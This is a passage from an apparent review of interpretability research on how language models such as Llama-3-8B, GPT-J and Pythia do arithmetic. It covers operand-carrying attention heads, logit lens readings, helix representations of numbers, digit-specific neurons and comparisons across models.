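|---|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | First | 19.2% | 98.0% |
| L15H13 | Second | 37.4% | 47.5% |
| L15H3 | Third | 74.7% | 2.0% |

L16H21 is nearly the only source of the first operand. If it delivers 30 instead of 42, the model almost always answers as though the prompt contained 30. Blocking only its attention to the first operand reduces accuracy to 10.1%, while blocking its attention to either of the others has no effect.

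Several heads carry the third operand to the last token. Removing L15H31 alone lowers accuracy only to 98.0%. But when L15H3 has already been removed, removing L15H31 lowers accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%, and removing L16H1 as well lowers it to 12.1%. Testing one head at a time would have missed both backups, L15H31 and L16H1. The backups also explain L15H3's low rate of switching, because they still deliver the original third operand while L15H3 delivers the new one.

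These figures come from a small set of prompts with one operation, but they were obtained by changing one number at a time, a test missing from the LLaMA2-7B work.

### Late heads that display the answer

Mamidanna and colleagues also applied the logit lens separately to the output of each head and each MLP at the last token. In both the full model and the subgraph, the correct answer began to appear reliably among the top three tokens around layer 24. Only two attention heads, L26H3 and L28H18, consistently favoured the correct answer. Both attended mostly to the start marker, so their attention patterns are uninformative.

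The heads cannot get the answer from the marker, because nothing comes before it and its vector is therefore identical in every prompt. They may get it from the other positions they attend to, possibly from the last token itself, where the MLPs have already begun to write it. If it comes from the last token, the heads would only repeat what the stream already contains.

The causal tests are consistent with this reading. Khan and colleagues found that the answer was among the top three tokens for L28H18 on 45.5% of prompts and for L26H3 on 39.4%, but accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed either head. Yan silenced every head from layer 17 on, including these two, and two-operand addition still worked. Both results concern addition, so they don't show that late heads are redundant for multiplication, whose circuit contains five heads after layer 16.

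The MLPs show the same mismatch between logit lens results and effect on accuracy. The last MLP, in layer 31, gives the answer a high score through the unembedding matrix, but accuracy without it is still 99.0%. The MLP in layer 20 has the answer among its top five tokens on only 5.1% of prompts, but accuracy without it falls to 73.7%. Its output must help later layers in a form that the logit lens doesn't reveal. In Khan and colleagues' study, the agent based on Gemini-3.1-Pro described seven of the ten components wrongly, often because it treated an answer visible through the logit lens as evidence of a causal role. The agent based on Claude-Sonnet-4.6 got eight right and two partly right.

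### Partial sums at earlier tokens

In the subgraph, the vector at "20" in "42 + 20 + 15 =" never contains information about 42. Averaging removes that information through layer 14, and from layer 15 on the position can attend only to itself and the start token. The model therefore does not need to calculate 62 at the second operand and add 15 later. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that it does not compose calculations across token positions. They suspect, but did not test, that this is because training teaches the model to predict the next token at every position, which may leave no capacity there for intermediate results.

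The experiment shows only that such a partial sum is unnecessary, so the intact model might still form one. Khan and colleagues' figures make it unlikely that the model relies on it. If 62 were available at "20", L15H13 could read it there, and the model would still answer correctly when L16H21 could not attend to the first operand. But the model then fails on nine prompts out of ten.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked for carried partial results in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts define one variable through another, such as a = 3 + b with b = 3 + 2, which gives a = 8. Each prompt has a partner with the same answer but a different value of b, such as a = 2 + b with b = 4 + 2. In every layer, Merin replaced the residual stream at the five tokens between the definition of b and the answer position with the streams from the partner. If these tokens carried the value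 of b, the model should now calculate 3 + 6 = 9, which neither prompt has as its answer. It did so in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the token of the operand itself.

In a second set of pairs, which had different answers, the model switched to the partner's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the "=" just before the answer position. The results on Merin's prompts are therefore consistent with a weak early version of the answer, but the partial result is not carried forward on its own. Merin also found that a probe could recover b at the last token of the question with up to 58% accuracy, although replacing the entire vector there had no effect on the answer.

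These results do not rule out a partial sum at the last token. In Llama-3-8B, the second and third operands arrive there in layer 15 and the first in layer 16, so the MLP in layer 15 could add 20 and 15 before 42 arrives. Khan and colleagues used the logit lens to look for sums of two operands in the output of the layer 20 MLP and found no sign of them, but they did not examine layer 15 this way. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers. It reports that causal models with a partial sum of two operands partly match the network between layers 5 and 11, and that the degree of match changes only gradually across these layers.

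### Operator precedence

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (October 2025), Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues report intermediate results in a Llama model, which at first seems to contradict Mamidanna and colleagues. They gave LLaMA 3.2-3B, a smaller, instruction-tuned model, expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". Each combines addition or subtraction with multiplication or division, some include parentheses, and all operands are between 1 and 9. The model answered 4,401 of 8,547 prompts correctly. In 2,799 (63.6%) of the correctly answered prompts, the intermediate result (9 in this example) was the top token in the logit lens at some layer between 16 and 27. It always reached the top after an MLP, not after attention.

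The description of this test gives the layers but not the token position. If the readings come from the last token, the two studies are compatible, because Mamidanna and colleagues' conclusion concerns earlier positions. The tasks also differ, since Mamidanna and colleagues used only plus and minus in their three-operand prompts. The model can add three numbers in any order or all at once, but in "2 + 3 * 3" it has to treat the multiplication differently from the addition.

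Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained linear probes for the intermediate result, and these probes scored high from the first layers on. The scores don't show that the model has computed the result by then, because a linear probe can score well from the operands alone. A sum is a linear function of its operands, and a linear function of two numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 9 accounts for 88% of the variance in their product.

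Their evidence on precedence itself comes from the operator tokens. After the attention in layer 0, a probe at these tokens predicted with 100% accuracy whether the model has to apply the operator first or second. Swapping selected dimensions of the vectors at "+" and "*" also promoted the answer from the wrong order in several examples. For "3 + 4 * 5 =", that would be 35 instead of 23.

The perfect probe score calls for some caution. At the "*" in "2 * (3 + 4)", the model has not yet read the parenthesis, so its vector is the same as in "2 * 3 + 4" unless the tokenizer merges "*" and "(" into one token. A probe can therefore score perfectly only if the tokenizer merges them or the test prompts don't include both cases.

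Early exchange of information about the operators would not conflict with the two-layer window, because precedence depends only on the operators and parentheses, which Mamidanna and colleagues' averages keep fixed. Applying their averaging and masking to "2 + 3 * 3 =" would show whether the last token can still gather all three numbers in two layers when the multiplication has to come first.

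## 2025 and 2026: What the heads carry to the last token

In Llama-3-8B, L16H21 brings the first operand to the last token and L15H13 brings the second. For "36 + 62 =", L16H21 has to write something that depends on 36, but the patching experiments don't show what. It could be a vector that identifies 36 as a whole, separate encodings of the digits 3 and 6, or several partial features, such as "about 35" and "ends in 4, 5 or 6", that identify 36 only in combination. A single head could carry any of these, because each head in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B uses 128-dimensional vectors.

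### A number as a line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a specific form for these vectors. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and described each number a by nine functions:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first function is the size of the number. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle with period 10, because they end in the same digit, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100. The circle with period 2 only distinguishes even from odd. A matrix fitted by linear regression turns the nine values into a vector in the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the resulting shape a generalized helix.

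To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran it on a prompt with a different first operand, replaced the vector at that operand's position with the fitted vector for the original operand, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the model's own vector raised the logit by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21. An approximation using the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the flexibility of nine functions alone does not explain the result.

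The same study also examined what the heads write at the last token. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads reproduced 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, attend mainly to the operands and affect the answer mainly through later MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted these eleven to writing the helices of the two operands, five late heads to the helix of the sum, and the other four to all three helices. With these restrictions, the 20 heads kept almost 80% of the effect of their real outputs.

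This is the most direct evidence on the form in which GPT-J's heads carry operands to the last token. But the 80% covers all 20 heads together, so it doesn't show how much of the operand heads' own contribution the helix captures. The last-token fits were also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J. The authors suspect that Llama's MLPs, which are designed differently from GPT-J's, support additional methods of adding.

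Another of their tests helps explain why a model would carry the circles as well as the size. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 and added numbers by adding positions along it. The fit was very close (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A head that carried only a number's size would therefore carry too little information for accurate addition, unless the model encoded size far more precisely than it does.

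The helix describes the number vectors less completely for operations other than addition. When GPT-J had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix raised the answer's logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine main directions and 7.86 for the full vector. The three ranked the same way for division by 5. The number vectors must contain other structure that these operations use.

### Splitting attention into heads with one output each

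In April 2025, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* presented Lorsa, a method that trains a replacement for a whole attention layer. It replaces the whole layer because one head may perform several unrelated functions, and several heads may share one function. The replacement receives the same input as the original layer and learns to predict its output.

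Each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, and its replacement has about 32,000. Every new head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes along one direction, so its contribution at the last token is a fixed vector multiplied by a single number:

z = Σ A(j) · v(j), summed over all positions j up to the last token

Here A(j) is the attention weight on position j, and v(j) is how far the vector at that position extends in the head's reading direction. The terms of the sum show which positions the information came from. At each token, only the 128 heads with the largest z write anything. This sparsity makes the heads easier to interpret, since each one has to account for a recognizable part of the output in the few cases where it is active.

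An operand plot shows what such a head responds to in arithmetic. The researchers run all 10,000 prompts of the form "op1 + op2 =" with operands from 0 to 99 and colour each cell of a 100 × 100 grid by the head's activity. The first operand is on the horizontal axis, so a head that depends only on that operand produces vertical stripes. A head that responds to numbers between 27 and 43 produces one broad stripe, and a head that responds to numbers ending in 2 produces ten thin ones. A head that responded to the sum would produce diagonal stripes.

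For "36 + 62 =", the paper describes six heads, three for each operand. The name gives the layer first, counting from 0.

| Lorsa head | Operand | Active in the operand plot when the operand |
|---|---|---|
| 16.20791 | First | is between 27 and 43 |
| 16.20931 | First | ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 16.20947 | First | ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 15.3646 | Second | ends in 2 |
| 15.3813 | Second | is between 55 and 99 |
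| 15.4001 | Second | is between 38 and 63 |

No single head identifies an operand, but each group of three heads leaves only one candidate. For the first operand, 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in a digit on both lists. The two ranges for the second operand overlap from 55 to 63, where only 62 ends in 2. The heads' layers also match those of L15H13 and L16H21 in Llama-3-8B.

The ranges count against a strictly digit-by-digit transfer. A head that carried the tens digit 3 would be active from 30 to 39, but this one is active from 27 to 43. The groups of last digits fit the helix well. On the circle with period 10, the digits 4, 5 and 6 are neighbours, so a head whose reading direction is aligned with 5 gets 81% of the maximum value for 4 and 6 and 31% for 3 and 7. If the model stored each digit in an unrelated direction, we would not expect a head to group neighbouring digits.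 This connection is an inference from the two papers, and neither tests it.

The six heads come from an interpretation of one prompt. Up to 128 heads can be active in each layer, and the paper does not report the accuracy of a model that keeps only these six. In one of the paper's comparisons of training methods, the replacement failed to reproduce about 11% of the variance in the attention output. Groups of heads also share their query and key matrices, which, according to the paper, casts some doubt on whether each head can be understood separately.

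A longer list in the paper's appendix shows that the features depend on the operation. Head 15.3646 responds to any second operand ending in 2 in addition, but only to 2 or 12 in multiplication and only to 2 in division. Three of the five heads on the list play no part in addition or subtraction. One of these responds to 3, 6, 30 and 60 as the second operand in multiplication, and another to numbers around 62 and its multiples. The latter was also strongly active on a sentence about a boxer who landed 202 of 622 punches, in a text that goes on to give a percentage. Such extra features could partly explain why multiplication needs more heads than addition. They can't fully explain it, because the same three heads also respond in division, and six ordinary heads were enough for division in Llama-3-8B.

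The subtraction entry for 15.3646 is odd because the head responds when the smaller operand ends in 2, whichever position that operand is in. The smaller operand is second in "50 - 12 =" but first in "12 - 50 =". The head must either attend to a different position or find information about the first number at the position of the second. Nikankin and colleagues' test, which found that the shared heads copy only their own token, would not have revealed this because their subtraction prompts never had negative answers.

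### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic* (August 2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues argued that models handle each digit position separately, even when a number such as 347 is a single token. They gave the model one solved example and then a problem, as in "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =". All operands and answers had three digits, and none of the problems involved a carry.

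To find neurons that specialize in one position, they grouped the prompts by the pair of digits at that position. At the units position, "347 + 231" belongs to the group 7 and 1, together with "217 + 651". For each MLP neuron they then computed a Fisher score:

F = Σ n(c) · (μ(c) − μ)² / Σ n(c) · σ²(c)

The sums run over the groups c, where n(c) is the number of prompts in a group, μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in it, and μ is the mean over all prompts. The score is high if the activation differs between groups and varies little within them.

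Suppose the original prompt is 123 + 456, with answer 579, and a second prompt is 123 + 562, with answer 685. Copying only the units neurons at the last token in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B from the second run into the first should change the answer from 579 to 575. The table gives the percentage of 200 prompt pairs, differing only in the second operand, in which the top prediction changed from the original answer to exactly the expected mixed answer.

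| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

The changes are quite specific. Copying the hundreds neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the expected mixture in additions from 0.23% to 45.79%, while no other mixture gained more than about 5 percentage points. But the intervention also does some general damage. In the three additions for this model, the original answer lost between 57 and 79 points, and 25 to 30 of those went to answers that are not a mixture of the two results. The groups of neurons are also large, averaging 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B. The figures in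 the table come from the score threshold that worked best for each group.

Copying digit neurons from one prompt to another doesn't seem to copy the carry. When the researchers copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which would have included the carry from 7 + 5. The pattern-matching neurons of the earlier circuit study may belong to the same system, since the hundreds group included a neuron for results from 900 to 999.

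These findings concern calculation after the operands have arrived. The neurons are at the last token, in and after the layers where attention delivers the numbers, and they could pick out the units digit from a vector that contains the whole number. Baeumel and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the attention heads. They also tested Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes one digit per token. They found no units neurons at its last token, but the model only has to predict the first digit of the answer there, so the result can't be compared directly with the others.

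In a preparatory experiment, they swapped the output of a single attention layer at the last token between two prompts that differed in one operand. In Llama 3 8B, swapping layer 16 moved the prediction towards the other prompt's complete answer when the first operand differed, and swapping layer 15 did so when the second differed. The operands differed in all three digits, so one attention layer delivers all the digits of a number together. In OLMo 2 7B this transfer starts in layer 17 for additions, and in Llama 3 70B it happens in layer 39.

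Different heads within a layer could still carry different digits, though this is unlikely for the first operand. Swapping L16H21 alone almost always makes Llama-3-8B give the other prompt's answer in three-operand sums, which wouldn't happen if that head carried only the tens digit. Given the Lorsa results, the output of a head like L16H21 probably consists of several features that a later layer can use separately.

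An experiment in Llama-3.1-8B could directly test whether the model uses the range and last-digit features separately. The experimenter would run "36 + 62 =" and replace only the activity of the Lorsa heads that respond to the first operand's last digit, using their activity from "85 + 62 =". The range head would still signal a number between 27 and 43, and the copied activity would signal a final 5. If the MLPs combine the features freely, the model should answer 97, the sum of 35 and 62, which is the answer to neither prompt.

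### Operands as intermediate predictions

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the logit lens to read the stream at the last token after every attention block in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. Baeumel and colleagues had presented the same results at the MathNLP workshop in 2025. Each condition has 500 prompts of the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", with no solved examples and no number above 520, so that each number is a single token. The model gets 79% of the larger additions and 95% of the larger subtractions right.

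After the attention blocks of layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, the lens puts between 87% and 99% of the probability on number tokens. In 49% of the larger additions, the first operand is the top token after attention in at least one layer, and in 45% the second operand is. For both operands, this happens at layer 21 on average. Neither operand appears among the top predictions after an MLP, which is consistent with the view that attention moves the operands and MLPs transform them.

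Baeumel and colleagues also report that in 64% of cases only one operand appears. Since the model needs both, they conjecture that the other is present implicitly. On this view, the model works like a function whose argument is the visible operand, while the hidden operand gradually turns into the result.

They tested the conjecture on prompts with three operands, such as "Please calculate 75 + 16 - 48 =", expecting the model to succeed if at least two operands and both operators became visible. GPT-NeoX-20B answered at most 12% of these prompts correctly, and in 62% of the prompts no more than one operand became visible. This fits the conjecture only loosely, because the model also failed on most of the other 38%, where two or more operands were visible. With so few correct answers, the test can't show that success depends on visible operands.

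### Is one operand really hidden?

The 64% doesn't by itself show that one operand takes the place of the other. The paper leaves unclear whether it is a share of all queries or only of those in which an operand appears. The subtraction results suggest the latter. In subtraction, the first operand appears in 43% of queries and the second in 32%. The paper gives 55.2% for the two together, which can only mean that at least one of them appears. Both must then appear in about 20% of queries and just one in about 35%. That 35% is 64% of the queries with a visible operand, close to the 66% that the paper reports as mutually exclusive.

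If the addition figure has the same basis, both operands appear in about 25% of additions, only one in 44% and neither in 31%. If the operands appeared independently, at rates of 49% and 45%, both would appear in 22% of additions. They therefore appear together about as often as they would by chance, or slightly more often. This is not what one would expect if the model made one operand explicit and kept the other implicit.

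The conjecture also doesn't cover subtractions in which neither operand ever reaches the top of the list. Both numbers are then implicit, so a function has no visible argument to act on. Even if the two operands never appeared in the same query, at least 25% of subtractions would show neither. The model gets 95% of subtractions right, so it must answer at least 20% of all subtractions correctly without either operand reaching the top.

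A simpler explanation is that the lens detects an operand only when its representation happens to point towards the operand's own output token. 306 counts as visible only if it scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Features such as "about 300" and "ends in 6" raise the scores of many numbers at once, so the operand may not come first. Other features may not resemble output tokens at all, like most of what the early MLP neurons in Llama-7B write about a number.

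In GPT-NeoX-20B, the operator affects the answer 23 layers before the lens consistently shows it. The lens first shows "+" consistently after the attention in layer 37, where it is the top token in 97.6% of the larger additions. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 14 at the last token with the output from the matching subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 points. Their other swaps changed one operand at a time, as in "78 + 62" and "78 + 93", and suggested that input information is transferred in layers 12 to 19. The operands become visible in the lens slightly later, at layer 21 on average.

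It isn't enough for a correct answer, either, that the operands appear as intermediate predictions. They also appear in GPT-2 XL, after both attention and MLPs, but this smaller model solves at most 8% of these problems.

The operand swaps nearly test the conjecture, but the results are averages over all prompts. A useful comparison would separate the queries in which the second operand becomes visible in the lens from those in which it doesn't. If swapping the same layers changes the answer from 140 to 171 equally often in both groups, the second operand arrives by the same route whether or not the lens shows it.

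That would show which route the operands take to the last token, but not the form in which they are carried. To test the form, an experimenter could remove from each attention output only the component in the direction of the operand's own output token, which gives the operand its score in the lens. If the model still answers correctly, the operand's visibility in the lens is a by-product, and both numbers travel in another form. Under the conjecture, accuracy should fall sharply when this component is removed for the visible operand and stay about the same when it is removed for the hidden one.

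## Comparing GPT-J, Pythia, LLaMA, Mistral and Llama 3

Most of the head-by-head evidence comes from Llama-3-8B and two older LLaMA models with seven billion parameters. The same research groups repeated parts of their experiments on other models, often in an appendix and with fewer measurements. In every model they tested, attention in the middle layers brings the numbers to the last token, and the answer appears there at about the point the transfer ends. The transfer takes only two layers in Llama-3-8B but seven or eight in Pythia and GPT-J. Those two models are also much worse at arithmetic, which makes the difference hard to interpret.

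### The late MLPs in other models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated their GPT-J experiment on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on arithmetic. They also ran GPT-J on numbers written as words. Each time, they measured what share of the total MLP effect comes from the last-token MLPs in the upper half of the model, once using prompt pairs with different answers and once using pairs with the same answer.

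| Model | Accuracy | Late MLP share, different answers | Late MLP share, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The late MLPs' share falls sharply in every row when the answer stays the same. If the other MLPs had the same total effect in both conditions, the late MLPs' effect fell by 84% in Goat, 86% in LLaMA, 92% in Pythia and 93% in GPT-J. The late MLPs at the last token therefore respond mainly to the answer in all four models.

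The smaller drop in LLaMA and Goat may come from the prompts. These models write one digit per token, so the researchers limited answers to single digits. They also used 20 pairs of prompts per template instead of 50. The share doesn't rise with accuracy, since Pythia is the least accurate model and has the largest share. Extra training on arithmetic barely changed the share. Goat is less accurate than LLaMA on these prompts, mostly because it gets only 54.0% of divisions right, compared with 88.7% for LLaMA.

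The lower share for number words may partly result from the scoring. GPT-J splits larger number words into several tokens, so the researchers used only "one" to "twenty". With so few possible answers, the model probably gives the counterfactual's answer a higher probability to begin with, so the indirect effect can't reach the very large values that an unlikely answer produces.

### Where the transfer ends and the answer appears

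The next table compares the locations. Each percentage is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. "Masking" means preventing the last token from reading other tokens in layers outside a chosen range.

| Model | Layers | Method | Layers of the transfer | Answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | Patching whole layers (Stolfo and colleagues) | 11–18 (39–64%) | 19–20 (68–71%) |
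| GPT-J | 28 | Masking (Mamidanna and colleagues) and linear probes (Nikankin and colleagues) | 9–16 (32–57%) | from 17 (61%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | Masking and linear probes, as above | 9–15 (28–47%) | from 14 (44%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Masking and linear probes, as above | 15–16 (47–50%) | from 16 (50%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | Swapping attention layers (Baeumel and colleagues) and linear probes (Nikankin and colleagues) | 39 (49%) | from 39 (49%) |
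| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | Similarity of MLP inputs and outputs to number tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 13–18 (41–56%) | from 18 (56%) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | Similarity, as above | 13–18 (33–45%) | from 18 (45%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | Similarity, as above | 13–20 (41–63%) | from 20 (63%) |

There is more independent evidence for GPT-J than for the other models. Patching whole attention layers had the largest effect in layer 13. L13H9, the head whose removal badly hurt subtraction in Yu and Ananiadou's knockouts, is in that layer, and two more of their five strongest heads, L14H14 and L15H6, are in the next two layers. Most of Kantamneni and Tegmark's eleven operand heads are in layers 9 to 14. These results fit the range identified by masking.

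No fixed layer number or fixed fraction of the depth describes all the models. The answer can first be decoded with probes at layers 14, 16 and 17 in the three smaller models and at layer 39 in Llama-3-70B, so the location roughly follows depth. But although LLaMA2-13B has eight more layers than LLaMA2-7B, operand similarity starts to rise at layer 13 and peaks at layer 18 in both. Only the end of the decline differs, at layer 28 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 35 in LLaMA2-13B. These similarity layer numbers may be off by one, because the main text of Zhang and colleagues' paper puts the rise in LLaMA2-7B between layers 12 and 17.

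The design of the models explains part of the gap between the transfer and the point where the answer becomes readable. GPT-J runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so the MLP in layer 17 is the first to process what attention writes in layer 16. In Llama-3-8B, the MLP in layer 16 can already use what attention writes in the same layer. Consistent with this difference, probes can read the answer from layer 17 in GPT-J and from layer 16 in Llama-3-8B. Pythia doesn't fit this pattern, because it also runs the two in parallel but its answer is readable from layer 14, before the masking range ends.

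The probes' training data could explain this. Nikankin and colleagues train them on all the prompts that a model answers correctly, and the mix of operations differs between models. With operands from 0 to 300, there are about 90,000 possible divisions, roughly as many as additions. Based on these counts and the accuracy on each operation, divisions make up about 70% of the correct prompts for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, but about 38% for Llama-3-8B. Half of the divisions have the answer 0. A probe for Pythia can therefore score well by detecting that the first operand is smaller than the second, which the model may compute earlier than an exact sum. Comparing the models only on additions would avoid this problem.

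Zhang and colleagues also patched every head in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B and again found a small set of important ones in the middle layers. They used the ranking for LLaMA2-13B to choose 32 of its 1,600 heads for fine-tuning. This raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 28.7% to 46.3%, compared with 44.6% after fine-tuning the whole model. This suggests that the ranking finds heads useful for arithmetic in a model of this size too, but it doesn't show that these heads carry operands.

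### Longer transfers in Pythia and GPT-J

Mamidanna and colleagues also applied their averaging and masking to Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama-3-8B, the averaging covers 15 layers, and the last token then attends to the other tokens for two. The corresponding numbers are nine and seven in Pythia-6.9B, and nine and eight in GPT-J. Neither Pythia-6.9B nor GPT-J answers three-operand prompts well, so the researchers tested them only on two-operand prompts.

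The boundaries are also less clear in the older models. Llama-3-8B works almost perfectly up to a certain layer and fails at the next, whereas Pythia and GPT-J get worse gradually. Averaging over more than about 11 layers ruins their performance, but several combinations of averaging and reading give similar results. The researchers chose nine and seven, and nine and eight, by inspecting all the combinations, so the exact lengths are less meaningful than the two layers in Llama-3-8B.

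Even with these longer ranges, the reduced models lose many of the full models' correct answers. The table gives each full model's accuracy on operands from 0 to 100 and the reduced model's faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's correct answers that it keeps.

| Operation | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0.953, keeps 0.771 | 0.584, keeps 0.620 | 0.559, keeps 0.647 |
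| A − B | 0.518, keeps 0.889 | 0.226, keeps 0.551 | 0.357, keeps 0.506 |
| A × B | 0.737, keeps 0.503 | 0.131, keeps 0.780 | 0.316, keeps 0.794 |
| A ÷ B | 0.814, keeps 0.779 | 0.220, keeps 0.490 | 0.313, keeps 0.440 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the same architecture as Llama-3-8B and uses the same two layers, 15 and 16. These layers are enough for adding and subtracting three numbers, as the reduced model keeps between 96.7% and 99.5% of the correct answers on the four three-operand tasks. The reduced model does worse than the reduced Llama-3-8B on every two-operand task, especially multiplication, where it keeps 50.3% of the correct answers, compared with 71.0%. About half of Llama-3.1-8B's correct multiplications therefore depend on something outside this subgraph.

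Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that Pythia and GPT-J transfer information less efficiently than Llama. In an efficient transfer, a few heads would each copy a complete operand, as L15H13 and L16H21 appear to do. If GPT-J divides an operand among many heads in different layers, blocking the transfer in any of those layers would remove part of the operand. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 20 heads to reproduce most of the attention effect in GPT-J, which is consistent with this explanation. However, they chose those heads with a different test, so the count is not directly comparable with the six heads that are enough for addition in Llama-3-8B.

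### Weak transfer or weak arithmetic

GPT-J and Pythia fail on most of the addition and subtraction problems that Llama 3 solves. With operands from 0 to 300 and no solved examples in the prompt, Nikankin and colleagues measured 97% accuracy on addition for both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, 30% for Pythia-6.9B and 23% for GPT-J. On subtraction, the two Llama models reached 96% and 99%, Pythia 4% and GPT-J 9%. The gap was much smaller in division, where Pythia got 75% right and Llama-3-70B 73%. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the older models' high division scores to the uneven spread of answers, since half of the prompts have the answer 0.

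A less accurate model can look as if it transfers information to the last token less efficiently, even when its heads work in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer's logit is 4 above the next highest in Llama and 0.5 above it in GPT-J. If masking a layer lowers this margin by 1 logit in each model, Llama still answers correctly and GPT-J doesn't. Restricting the test to correct answers doesn't remove the difference, because both models answer correctly before masking. Poor transfer could also be what lowers GPT-J's accuracy, if its heads deliver an imprecise version of the operands to its MLPs.

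The table above doesn't support a simple link between accuracy and faithfulness. Llama-3.1-8B gets only about half of the subtractions right, but the reduced model keeps 88.9% of those correct answers. The model's low accuracy may depend on the form of the prompt, since it answers 95.6% of A − B − C prompts correctly. GPT-J and Pythia are poor at multiplication, yet their reduced models do best on it, while the reduced Llama models do worst on it.

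Pythia may only be getting the easy multiplications right. About 12% of the roughly 3,400 ordered pairs of operands from 0 to 100 with a product below 1,000 contain a 0 or a 1, and Pythia answers 13.1% of its prompts correctly. If these are mostly the same prompts, the faithfulness of 0.780 describes how Pythia handles multiplication by 0 and 1. Tokenization may also lower these scores. GPT-J and Pythia split numbers above 520 into several tokens, and more than a third of the allowed products exceed 520. Mamidanna and colleagues give a single limit of 999 for all answers and don't mention a lower one for the older models.

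GPT-J's accuracy also varies widely with the prompt, so the model can serve as its own control. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, it got more than 80% of the sums below 100 right. To test whether GPT-J still needs eight layers on such sums, an experiment could mask attention on them alone and compare the results with Llama-3-8B's on prompts where the correct answer has an equal lead. If it does, the longer transfer is a property of the model and not a side effect of its weak arithmetic.

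Another control is to follow one model through its training, which keeps the architecture and tokenizer the same. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the MLP neurons of Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published intermediate versions. They studied versions from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final one at step 143,000. The neurons that the final model uses emerged gradually. In the earlier versions, these neurons accounted on average for 79% of the contribution of all the pattern-matching neurons. Disabling 25 neurons per layer that matched a given prompt reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. The MLPs therefore seem to rely on the same kind of mechanism throughout this period. The analysis doesn't cover the attention heads, so it doesn't show whether the transfer becomes shorter as a model improves.

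### Whole numbers and single digits

Llama 3, GPT-J and Pythia encode each operand in these experiments as one token, whereas LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits. The latter three split "226 - 68 =" into "2", "2", "6", "-", "6", "8" and "=", so the first operand occupies three positions.

Attention heads could then fetch 226 in several ways. One head could attend to all three digits, although it would need to keep track of their order. Separate heads could fetch one digit each. Or early layers could gather the whole number at its final digit, and a later head could copy it from there. Only the last resembles the arrangement in Llama-3-8B.

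The models also differ in how they output the answer. Llama 3 has to produce 158 in one step from the "=" position, while a digit-splitting model first predicts "1", then predicts "5" from the prompt with "1" appended, and finally predicts "8". The final 8 depends only on the operands' last digits, while the first digit depends on the size of the whole difference, so the heads that matter could differ from one step to the next. The "last token" is also at a different position at each step.

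The LLaMA experiments of Stolfo and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues required only one digit of output, so their agreement with the Llama 3 results is narrower than it looks.

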